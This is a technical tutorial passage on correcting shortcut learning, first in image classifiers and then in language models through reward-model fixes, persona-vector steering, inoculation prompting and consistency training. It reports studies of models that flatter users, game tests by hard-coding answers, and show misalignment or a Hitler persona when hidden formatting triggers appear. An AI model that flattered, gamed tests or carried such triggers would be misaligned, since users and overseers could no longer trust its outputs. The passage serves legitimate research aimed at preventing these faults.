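A developer may not need to discard so much data if a few examples cause most of the model's reliance on the shortcut. In the hand-worked model with logistic loss, if the bird alone gives a clear photograph a margin of 3, that photograph's push on the background's weight is scaled by $1/(1+e^3)$, or about 0.05. If the bird is hidden behind reeds, its margin is zero and the factor is 0.5, about ten times as large. Pruning the common-group images in which the bird is hardest to see could therefore weaken the shortcut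 while removing little data. Training-data attribution can help find these images by estimating how each one affects the loss on a small balanced set. There is much less evidence for pruning than for balancing, so pruning needs to be compared with removing the same number of images at random.

### Training for the worst group

Fixed weights depend on how rare a group is and take no account of how badly the model handles it. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the loss of whichever group is currently worst off:

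$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

In the version that Sagawa and colleagues developed for their original Waterbirds study, every group starts with the same weight $q_g$, and training repeats these steps:

1. Pick a group $g$ at random, then an example from that group, and compute its loss $\ell$.
2. Multiply $q_g$ by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, then rescale all the group weights so that they add up to 1.
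3. Update the model: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla_\theta \ell$.

The constants $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ are step sizes. Suppose waterbirds on land have a loss of 2, the other three groups have a loss of 0.1, and $\eta_q$ is 0.01. If the losses stay the same, 100 updates per group will raise the weight of waterbirds on land from 25% to 69%. A rare group that the model already classifies well does not gain weight in this way.

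Memorisation undermines group DRO too, because a network that has memorised every training image has almost no loss in any group. With default settings, group DRO reached 76.9% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group and 41.1% on the worst CelebA group, the latter no better than ordinary training. A much stronger penalty on large weights raised these figures to 84.6% and 86.7%. The same penalty lowered accuracy on the worst group under ordinary training, so it helps only when combined with group DRO.

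Small groups still tend to lose more accuracy between training and test. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group rose to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

They then searched a wider range of settings, chose each model by its worst-group accuracy on validation data, and compared the methods. MultiNLI is a natural language inference dataset in which words such as "never" tend to accompany contradictions.

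| Worst-group accuracy (average accuracy) | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

Reweighting did well on both image datasets because the search could choose settings that prevented memorisation.

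The group labels don't have to be perfect. Another CelebA test replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the right labels and 37.8% with ordinary training.

### Group labels for a small set

A developer who has group labels for only a few hundred images can correct a finished model by retraining its last layer. The developer freezes the other layers and trains a new last layer on a set with the same number of images from every group. In the hand-worked model, the first push towards a shortcut was proportional to $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the shortcut's reliability. In a balanced set $p$ is one half, so this push is zero.

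Last-layer retraining depends on the frozen layers having kept the core feature, as pretrained networks mostly seem to do. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can improve performance on the worst-performing group but leaves the model susceptible to the shortcut.

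The balanced set should also contain images that the network hasn't trained on. If the network has memorised an image, its loss is close to zero and retraining on it changes very little. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) avoids this by training the features on one part of the data and the final classifier on another. The only extra setting is the fraction of labels that goes to each part.

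Another option is to project the feature out of the activations. For images of a single class, the developer subtracts the average activations of those without the feature from the average of those with it, and scales the difference to length 1. This gives a direction $v$. (Mixing classes would put part of the core feature into $v$.) An extra step in the network then replaces each set of activations $h$ with

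$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v + (v \cdot z)\,v$$

where $z$ is the average for images without the feature. Every image then has the same amount of the feature, so later layers can't use that direction to tell images apart.

The projection does little damage to the core feature only if $v$ is nearly at right angles to that feature's direction. If the cosine between them is 0.1, the projection removes 1% of the core feature's signal along its own direction, and if it is 0.6, it removes 36%. Later fine-tuning should change only the layers after the projection, because the earlier layers may otherwise learn to encode the shortcut in a new direction.

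A related method leaves the activations alone and adds a penalty for sensitivity to the feature:

$$\text{loss} = \ell + \lambda\left(\nabla_h\,\text{score} \cdot v\right)^2$$

If the score is $2h_1 + c\,h_2$ and $h_2$ encodes the background, the penalty is $\lambda c^2$. Fine-tuning therefore shrinks $c$ and leaves the weight on $h_1$ at 2.

A developer who can label the feature throughout the training data can also make the network less likely to encode it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Not to Learn*, trained a second network to predict the feature from the first network's activations, while training the first to make this prediction fail. When trained on digits whose colour indicated the answer, their classifier did about as well as one trained on grey images.

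### No group labels for training

Just Train Twice uses a model's early mistakes as a substitute for group labels. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, describe two passes:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way, stop before it memorises the exceptions, and record the set $E$ of training examples it gets wrong.
2. Train a new model from the start, counting every example in $E$ $\lambda$ times:

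$$\lambda \sum_{(x,y) \in E} \ell(x,y) + \sum_{(x,y) \notin E} \ell(x,y)$$

On Waterbirds, $E$ contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, or 49 images. These made up 19.1% of $E$, so $E$ held about 257 images. More than half of the rest showed waterbirds on water, which the first model misclassified because waterbirds of any kind are uncommon. In the second pass, a $\lambda$ of 20 would raise waterbirds on land from 1.2% to about 10% of the training data, and all waterbirds from 23% to about 48%. The method therefore corrects label skew as well as correlation skew, and both corrections seem to matter. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from $E$, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%.

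Across Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and a set of online comments, Just Train Twice closed an average of 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO. Average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.3% on Waterbirds and from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA. The error set has to stay fixed, because worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 72.1% when the researchers recomputed the set every 20 passes through the data.

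Counterfactual examples go further by creating the missing images. For Waterbirds, a developer could simply paste birds onto new backgrounds. Counterfactual knowledge distillation works on images that nobody can cut apart so easily:

1. Train an image generator on the same skewed data.
2. For each image, use the generator to find a small, realistic change that reverses the classifier's answer.
3. Ask a teacher who knows the subject what the changed image shows.
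4. If the correct label hasn't changed, add the image to the training set with that label. Otherwise discard it.
5. Fine-tune the classifier on the enlarged set.

Suppose the classifier changes its answer from "landbird" to "waterbird" when the generator puts a lake behind a sparrow. The teacher still labels the image "landbird", so it is added to the dataset as a landbird on water. This can add examples to a group that had none, which reweighting, group DRO and last-layer retraining can't do.

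### A comparison on scarce data

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five of these methods under difficult conditions. Four of their five image collections each had 800 training images and 200 validation images. In one version of each of these four, the shortcut matched the label in 98% of images, which left two rare groups, while the other version had only one rare group. In both versions, each rare group had 8 training images and 2 validation images.

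The tasks and shortcuts were:

- **Squares:** judging the brightness of a small square, with the background's brightness as the shortcut.
- **Smiling:** recognising smiles in CelebA portraits, with the opacity of a watermark as the shortcut.
- **Blond:** recognising blond hair in CelebA portraits, with gender as the shortcut.
- **Tissue:** detecting breast cancer in microscope images, with the colour cast of two hospitals' images as the shortcut.
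- **Follicles:** telling early ovarian follicles from growing ones, with their size as the shortcut. This collection has 1,507 images, and its skew occurred naturally.

The researchers trained one network from scratch on each version and then applied every method to that same network. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test set, in percent, when the methods had the true group labels. (Counterfactual distillation doesn't use them.)

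| Data | Uncorrected | Counterfactuals | Sensitivity penalty | Projection | Group DRO | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two rare groups | 1.8 | 88.3 | 53.6 | 37.3 | 50.3 | 4.8 |
| Squares, one rare group | 12.0 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 63.0 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| Smiling, two | 7.3 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 27.6 | 4.8 | 34.1 |
| Smiling, one | 1.0 | 84.4 | 65.4 | 14.3 | 42.7 | 1.5 |
| Blond, two | 38.2 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 38.8 | 39.4 | 35.8 |
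| Blond, one | 40.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 55.8 | 43.0 | 41.8 |
| Tissue, two | 9.2 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 62.6 | 53.9 | 23.0 |
| Tissue, one | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 65.3 | 75.6 | 60.5 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.8 |
| Mean | 22.3 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 35.8 |

Four of the nine uncorrected networks got less than 10% of their worst group right, though most had classified every training image correctly. Delzer and Bender mainly judged the methods by accuracy averaged over the four groups. On that measure, counterfactual distillation came first on six of the nine datasets and second on two more. Its mean was 84.1%, compared with 78.9% for the sensitivity penalty, 75.2% for projection, 71.3% for group DRO, 68.8% for last-layer retraining and 64.7% with no correction. On worst-group accuracy, it led the sensitivity penalty by only 3 points.

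The ranking partly reflects the experiment's design. Last-layer retraining received no new images. On every dataset except Follicles, it had to use 32 training images, most of which the network already classified correctly. On Follicles, it had 372 images, of which the network initially classified 81.6% correctly, and it achieved the highest worst-group accuracy of any method. Group DRO normally trains a network from scratch, but here it had to correct one that was already trained.

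Counterfactual distillation, by contrast, had a very good teacher, a second network trained on balanced data. With four changed versions of each image, a human teacher would have to judge about 4,000 images for a dataset of 1,000, which could take longer than labelling the background or watermark in the original 1,000. Both researchers have co-written papers on the method, so an independent test would be valuable.

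It also failed completely on one version of the tissue data, and the researchers couldn't find out why. Judging whether a generated picture of tissue is realistic takes expert knowledge.

### When someone has to infer the groups

Four of the five methods need group labels, which most real datasets lack. Delzer and Bender tried to infer them by clustering the network's heat maps. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so they drew the cluster boundaries by hand. Even then, they got usable labels for only five of the nine datasets.

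The labels for the squares were nearly perfect, but in one version of the smiling data, only 20% of the images assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there. The clusters for hair colour often followed background colour instead of gender, and some of those for the tissue images followed a black bar that happened to appear only with healthy tissue. The background colour and the bar may have been additional shortcuts, which a correction aimed at gender or colour cast would have left in place.

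On those five datasets, using inferred labels instead of true ones lowered the mean group accuracy by about 1 point for group DRO and 3 to 4 points for the other three methods. All four still did better on average than no correction. Results on individual datasets varied much more. On Follicles, accuracy with the sensitivity penalty fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. On the smiling data with two rare groups, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 4.8% with the true labels and 40.8% with the inferred ones, which were poor. Poor labels are unlikely to have caused such a large improvement, so chance probably played a big part.

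### Tuning on two images

Chance affected the results mainly through the choice of settings. When a rare group has two validation images, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so one image changes the average accuracy over four groups by 12.5 points.

Suppose a developer tries 20 settings and tests each resulting model on two images from the rare group. If every model has 30% accuracy on that group, each has a 9% chance of getting both images right. If the results are independent, there is an 85% chance that at least one of the 20 models will do so. A much better model, with 80% accuracy, will miss at least one of the two images 36% of the time. The more settings the developer tries, the more likely it is that the top-scoring model did well by chance.

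This hurt projection and the sensitivity penalty most, because both have many settings. In one version of the hair-colour data, projection scored best after the first layer on the validation set but after the sixth on the test set. Group DRO had few settings, which may be why its results were steadier. Counterfactual distillation avoided the problem by using a different measure, the share of changed images for which the teacher agreed that the label had changed.

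A few more validation images can make a large difference. Liu and colleagues tuned Just Train Twice on smaller and smaller parts of the Waterbirds validation set. Worst-group accuracy was still 86.9% with 119 images, which would include about 14 waterbirds on land, but fell to 76.0% with half as many. The metric used for tuning matters even more. When they tuned for average accuracy on the full validation set, worst-group accuracy was 62.5%, lower than the 72.6% from ordinary training tuned for the worst group. Idrissi and colleagues likewise found that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

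### Does ordinary training do just as well?

Delzer and Bender cite several large benchmarks in which the special methods gave mixed results and ordinary training sometimes matched or beat them. If that holds generally, a developer could save a lot of work by tuning ordinary training well.

Tuning improves ordinary training. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 60.0% with Sagawa and colleagues' default settings, 63.7% after they searched for better settings, and 72.6% in Liu and colleagues' experiments. A study that compares a carefully tuned new method with ordinary training at default settings will therefore exaggerate the new method's benefit. Delzer and Bender put their uncorrected networks at a similar disadvantage by selecting them for overall validation accuracy.

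However, tuning didn't close the gap on these datasets. Group DRO still scored 19 points higher than the best of those three results on Waterbirds and 11 points higher than tuned ordinary training on MultiNLI. The choice of measure also explains some of the disagreement. Ordinary training minimises average loss, so it should be hard to beat on average accuracy when the test data have the same skew as the training data.

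The objection is therefore strongest against complicated methods, because simple balancing often gets most of the benefit. A new method should have to outperform balancing as well as ordinary training. The objection is a much weaker reason to leave a strong shortcut uncorrected.

### When balancing does harm

Balancing the labels while ignoring the groups can strengthen a shortcut. In the original Waterbirds data, a blurred bird on water has an 85% chance of being a waterbird. If a developer reweights the data by label alone, so that waterbirds make up half of it, the chance rises to 95%. The classifier is then even more likely to mislabel a landbird on water.

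Rare classes need particular care because their few images often share a setting. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that identifies speedboats by the sea around them. Giving the speedboat images more weight in training would also give more weight to the sea. The researchers compared networks trained on balanced and unbalanced versions of the same 100 classes, and found that the parts of the image the networks focused on differed much more for rare classes than for common ones. Their method takes the heat maps for the common classes that an image most resembles, favours those that are compact and unbroken, and trains the rare class's heat map to match them.

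Large weights also magnify the effect of labelling errors. If Waterbirds does label some towhees as waterbirds, each one on a land background gets a weight of 21.4. Just Train Twice has the same weakness, since a good model's mistakes on the training data will include the mislabelled images.

On MultiNLI, reweighting lowered average accuracy by 1.6 points and worst-group accuracy by about the same amount, though the worst-group drop is within the margin of error. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that reweighting overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others.

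Balancing also distorts probabilities. A model trained on equally weighted Waterbirds groups has learned that half of all birds are waterbirds. If the real share is 23%, an output of 0.50 should be 0.23, and the odds formula for label skew can correct it. Finally, the "shortcut" may carry useful information, as a hospital's pneumonia rate does, and removing it will then lower accuracy at that hospital. (And for tasks that combine several skills, an even mix can slow learning.)

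### Choosing a correction

1. **Decide whether the shortcut will fail in use.** If the feature will stay equally reliable, correcting it may only lower accuracy. If the model will go to new hospitals or new places, some loss of average accuracy is usually worth accepting.
2. **Collect validation images in which the shortcut fails.** The Waterbirds results suggest that about a dozen per rare group can be enough for rough choices, but a reliable final score needs far more. With only two or three, use a method with few settings and leave them at their defaults.
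3. **Set two baselines.** Tune ordinary training for worst-group accuracy, then do the same for group balancing, with a strong penalty on large weights or early stopping.
4. **If every training image has a group label, try group DRO.** Discarding data is a good alternative if the rarest group still has hundreds of images.
5. **If only a small set has group labels, retrain the last layer on images the network hasn't seen.** Check the loss on them first, because retraining can do little if it is already near zero. If that isn't enough, try projection or the sensitivity penalty, provided there are enough validation images to tune them.
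6. **If the training images have no group labels, try Just Train Twice.** It still needs the labelled validation images from step 2. If a group is nearly or completely empty, collect or create examples of it, and have someone who knows the subject check any generated ones.
7. **Test the corrected model on fresh images.** Look for other shortcuts as well as the original one, and correct the probabilities if the balancing changed the class shares.

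## Correcting a language model trained on skewed text or ratings

A language model can pick up a skew from people's ratings, which may favour the wrong feature of an answer, or from fine-tuning examples that teach an unwanted trait. Correcting skewed ratings requires new comparisons that separate that feature from the answer's quality. For fine-tuning examples, a developer can remove the bad ones or change what the model learns from them.

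### How ratings favour jargon and lists

To collect ratings, developers show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then train a reward model, which gives each answer a score $r$. The probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is modelled as

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

Finally, developers train the language model to write answers that score highly.

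*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a collection used to train many open reward models. When only one answer was formatted as a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. If nothing else distinguished the answers, a reward model fitted to these choices would add $\ln(0.655/0.345)$, or 0.64, to the score of a list and 0.18 to the score of an answer with jargon. Even the smaller bonus would make the model score the answer with jargon higher every time the two were otherwise equal, so a 54% preference can become a 100% one, which is an example of bias amplification.

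People might choose answers with lists because careful writers use lists. To isolate each feature, the researchers had a language model rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Both versions were therefore rewrites and differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the reward models' choices differed from the majority's on 39.4% of pairs on average. The reward models scored the longer answer higher 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time.

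### Adding counterfactual pairs

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues started with training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature. They added the feature to the rejected answer and fine-tuned the models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, sometimes mixed with ordinary pairs. The table gives the changes in percentage points. "Error" is the rate of disagreement with the human majority.

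| Feature | Change in how often models preferred it | Change in error | 95% interval for the change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.8 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.1 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |

The error for flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, though an increase this small could be due to chance. The researchers attribute it to overcorrection. The original models already preferred flattering answers less often than people did, and the new pairs made them prefer those answers even less often. The models had preferred lists about as often as people did, so making them prefer lists less often also increased their disagreement with people.

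Adding too many counterexamples can overcorrect a model. Suppose 1,000 pairs of answers differ in how much jargon they use, and people chose the answer with more jargon in 544 of them. Adding 88 pairs in which that answer loses would balance the data, but adding 750 would make it lose in 69% of all pairs. Before adding pairs, a developer should measure how often people prefer the feature when the answers are otherwise alike, and then stop when the model prefers it at the same rate.

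For flattery, even the human rate may be the wrong target. People chose the flattering answer about half the time, and a developer may want a model that flatters less than its raters would like. (Language models used as judges need more correction, since they chose it roughly 75–85% of the time.)

Raters' preference for typical text is harder to correct with added pairs, because every answer is typical to some degree. A developer who can estimate the strength $\alpha$ of this preference could cancel it by subtracting $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ from each rating. Without retraining the model, *Verbalized Sampling* prompts it for several answers and a probability for each, which recovers some of the lost variety.

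### Scoring training data with persona vectors

Fine-tuning examples can also teach a trait, such as malice or flattery, directly. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, describe how to extract a persona vector, the direction in a model's activations for one such trait:

1. Have a language model answer questions that invite the trait, first under an instruction to show it and then under an instruction to show its opposite.
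2. Use a second model to discard answers that didn't follow the instruction.
3. Run the model that will be fine-tuned on both sets of answers, and average its activations over the words of the answers.
4. Subtract one average from the other: $v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{opposite}}$.

This gives one vector per layer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, recommends the layer where steering has the strongest effect.

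A developer can then score training data before using it, by measuring how far its answers lie along the vector compared with reference answers to the same questions:

$$\text{score} = \frac{(\bar{h}_{\text{training}} - \bar{h}_{\text{reference}}) \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) apply a similar score to data that looks harmless. They found that ordinary instruction data made Llama 3 8B more willing to comply with harmful requests, although it could still tell these requests from harmless ones. They therefore built a vector from the difference between complying with harmful requests and refusing them, and used it to filter out the examples that pushed the model furthest towards compliance. The risky examples tended to be open-ended questions with long answers.

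A high persona vector score doesn't show how much harm the data will do. In the experiment on false news events, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that both false versions scored higher than true ones for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness. The vectors had detected that the claims were false, but they didn't identify which version was more harmful.

Removing flagged examples also removes anything useful in them, and the attribution experiment on career advice suggests that removing them may lower misalignment only slightly. Other methods keep the examples but change what the model learns from them.

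### Steering towards the trait during training

Preventative steering adds the persona vector to the activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards:

$$h' = h + \epsilon v$$

It seems odd to make a model more malicious in order to prevent malice, but a small calculation shows why it can work. Suppose the training answers fit best when the activation along the vector is 3, and the model's own activation $a$ starts at 0. With a squared error, training pushes $a$ by an amount proportional to

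$$3 - (a + \epsilon)$$

Without steering, $a$ rises to 3. If steering supplies 2, $a$ only needs to rise to 1. If steering supplies 5, training pushes $a$ down to −2, and the model ends up with less of the trait than it had at the start.

Grant and colleagues observed this reversal when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on malicious answers. Ordinary fine-tuning moved the model's activations 5.7 units forward along the vector, while fine-tuning with preventative steering moved them 7.0 units backward. In a separate test, forcing the training signal to point away from malice at every layer cut the trait score from 90.0 to 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 100. But deleting only the part of the signal along that direction left the score at 89.6, so the model can also learn malice through other directions.

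Steering can change behaviour it was not meant to change. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that teaches hallucination. In Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark fell from 72.3% to 4.4% with the strongest steering, while the hallucination score remained at 77.3%. Much of that improvement may have come from restoring refusals that the fine-tuning had weakened.

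When Llama 3.1 8B was steered against flattery, harmful requests succeeded more often on one benchmark (11.9%, up from 8.2%) and slightly less often on another. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed in any of these experiments, so that test would not have revealed the side effects. Each setting had only one run.

### Requesting the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting gets a similar result without changing the activations directly. The developer adds an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour to each training prompt, then leaves it out when people use the model. As when users asked for insecure code for a course, the request explains the behaviour, so the examples are weaker evidence that the assistant would behave this way unasked.

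Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested it on four kinds of data:

- **Code that games its tests:** Every training solution passed the visible test by hard-coding the answer. With two of four inoculation prompts, the trained model wrote more correct programs than it had before training, probably because the examples still taught it Python syntax and how to follow instructions.
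- **A correlation skew:** Restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience always had high ratings in training, and the researchers reversed this in the test. A prompt that described the pattern recovered most of the lost accuracy.
- **Flattery:** The user's answer to a maths problem was always right in training, so the model learned to agree with wrong answers too. Telling it to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced this, but "respond as if" worked much less well.
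- **Toxic replies:** Asking for a mean reply made later replies less toxic, and strongly worded requests worked best.

The researchers suggest testing candidate prompts before fine-tuning and choosing the one that most strongly produces the unwanted behaviour. The correlation between how strongly a prompt produced the behaviour and how well it later worked ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The method fails when no prompt produces the behaviour, for example because the model doesn't yet follow instructions. The developer also has to know what the unwanted behaviour is.

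In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replace the prompt with a small set of extra weights trained only on the unwanted trait. They freeze these weights, attach them during fine-tuning, and then discard them. This worked for a secret cipher that the original model couldn't write and for hate speech that it refused to write. Across nine set-ups, versions of this method had the best average trade-offs between suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping a good one, but the uncertainty was large.

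### Comparing the repairs

Grant and colleagues compared steering and inoculation on training data that also taught a harmless habit, writing in capitals. They set the strength of each method so that the model still learned about half of this habit. At those strengths, fine-tuning on strongly malicious answers gave a trait score of 33.3 with steering and 31.6 with inoculation, compared with 91.7 with no protection. Stronger settings prevented nearly all of the malice but also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals.

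If a model already had the trait, steering lowered the score by 61.0 points compared with unprotected training, while inoculation with three alternating prompts lowered it by 0.7. Inoculation with a single fixed prompt worked better than with alternating ones, but far less well than steering. Neither method was always better at preventing a model from acquiring the trait. On malicious data, inoculation worked better for Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 0.9 with inoculation and 55.8 with steering.

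*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) also tested mixing in clean data. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on harmful legal, medical and security advice. The table averages the results over these four datasets. The last column shows how much of the narrow bad behaviour the model still learned, which indicates whether a method blocks learning in general.

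| Method | Misaligned answers on general questions | Misaligned answers on the training subject |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% |
| Penalty for moving away from the original model | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| 5% random clean data | 2.2% | 35.5% |
| 5% selected clean data | 1.0% | 36.3% |

For the selected data, the researchers chose clean answers to which an aligned model assigned much higher probability than misaligned models did. They left out refusals because a large share of refusals made the trained model less coherent.

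The penalty stopped the model from learning a harmless task in which arithmetic symbols had new meanings. Steering failed in reinforcement learning, where a model generates its own answers and learns from rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised accuracy on maths problems from 66% to 91%, but with strong steering towards malice, accuracy fell to 38%, probably because the steered model produced few good answers to learn from. Inoculation and clean data did no harm in reinforcement learning.

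Carefully selected clean data seems to work better, judging by these figures. But the general questions didn't resemble the training data, and the main objection to these repairs concerns such questions.

### Traits that remain behind a trigger

A repaired model can still show a trait in contexts that resemble the training data, as happened with the mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversations. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment and found it after several kinds of repair.

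In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. But when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

Later corrective training reduced the problem much further. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, and 0.41% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked for a Python string. However, Dubiński and colleagues cite work at Anthropic in which safety training on chats removed misalignment on chat tests but left up to 70% of it on some tests of longer, more independent tasks.

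An inoculation prompt can itself become a trigger for the unwanted behavior. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that "You are evil" easily brought back misalignment in a model inoculated with a similar prompt. Dubiński and colleagues found less obvious triggers. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all with the same unusual formatting, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When a question had that formatting, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" cut this to 1% or less in seven of ten runs.

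Restoring the prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. Telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in some runs. With a different inoculation prompt, only close paraphrases of it triggered the persona, so the size of the problem varies a lot between prompts.

The prompt's meaning matters in inoculation, so the model isn't only learning to link the trait to a cue. When Grant and colleagues used random or neutral sentences as prompts, the models kept at least 95% of the malice. But when they changed the system prompt (the standing instruction before a conversation) after training, most of the malice left after inoculation disappeared, so part of the effect depends on context.

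Restoring the inoculation prompt causes less misalignment when the model wrote its own training answers. With the prompt restored, 11.6% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned after training on false trivia answers it had written itself, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. Including written reasoning also helped. Both conditions hold in reinforcement learning, which may be why Anthropic found that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% there.

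### When consistency entrenches a fault

If a trait depends on the prompt, an obvious remedy is to train the model to behave the same way whatever the prompt. Consistency training does this without human labels by using the model's own answers or activations as targets. But it may make the model consistently bad. For example, suppose a model flatters the user in 70% of its answers. If a developer samples three answers to each prompt and trains on the majority behaviour, 78% of the targets will be flattering. If the model flatters the user in 30% of its answers, only 22% of the targets will be flattering.

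In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven methods on 108 models they had deliberately given one of four faults. Five methods trained the model on answers it had selected, revised or scored. The other two trained it to produce the same answers or activations whether or not the prompt contained a misleading cue.

| Fault | Share of all runs that reduced it | Mean change, matched activations | Mean change, matched answers |
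|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming tests | 63% | −55.2 points | −48.5 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 points | −17.5 points |
| Relying on a misleading correlation | 50% | +9.5 points | −13.2 points |
| Flattery | 25% | +18.8 points | +10.0 points |

The likely reason is that models flatter in a consistent way but game tests in many different ways. When two models of different sizes produced training answers for the same prompts, their answers differed about ten times as much for gaming tests as for flattery. Training a model on its own most likely answers didn't increase flattery, so the selection and revision steps probably did. The increase occurred mostly in base models and was nearly absent in models that had already had instruction training.

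Consistency training may still suit cases where the inoculation prompt triggers the unwanted behavior after training. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) trains an inoculated model to give the same answers with the inoculation prompt as it gives without it. Those answers are good targets only if the model behaves well without the prompt, so a developer needs to check that first.

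### Testing a repaired model

General questions aren't enough to test a repaired model, and what to add depends on the repair.

| Repair | What to add to the test |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual rating pairs | Human preference rates for each feature, including features that were already about right |
| Removing flagged examples | A comparison with removing the same number at random |
| Mixing in clean data | Prompts with the subject, format and setting of the bad examples |
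| Later corrective training | The same prompts, plus long tasks if the corrective examples were short chats |
| Preventative steering | Several safety benchmarks, and harmless skills taught by the same data |
| Inoculation prompting | The inoculation prompt, paraphrases, its opposite, and harmless prompts that share a few of its words |
| Consistency training | Every fault the model had before, especially flattery |

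Each test should include the original model and a copy fine-tuned without the repair. If the original also misbehaves under a prompt that requests bad behaviour, that behaviour isn't evidence of a hidden trigger. Researchers should also repeat the training, because results can vary between runs. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of the inoculated GPT-4.1 models never called themselves Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time.

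Testers need many answers to detect a rare failure. If 0.41% of a model's answers were misaligned, a sample of 100 would contain none of them about two thirds of the time, and a tester would need about 730 independent answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Further training can change the result, so the developer should repeat the tests after every later stage of training, including the last.
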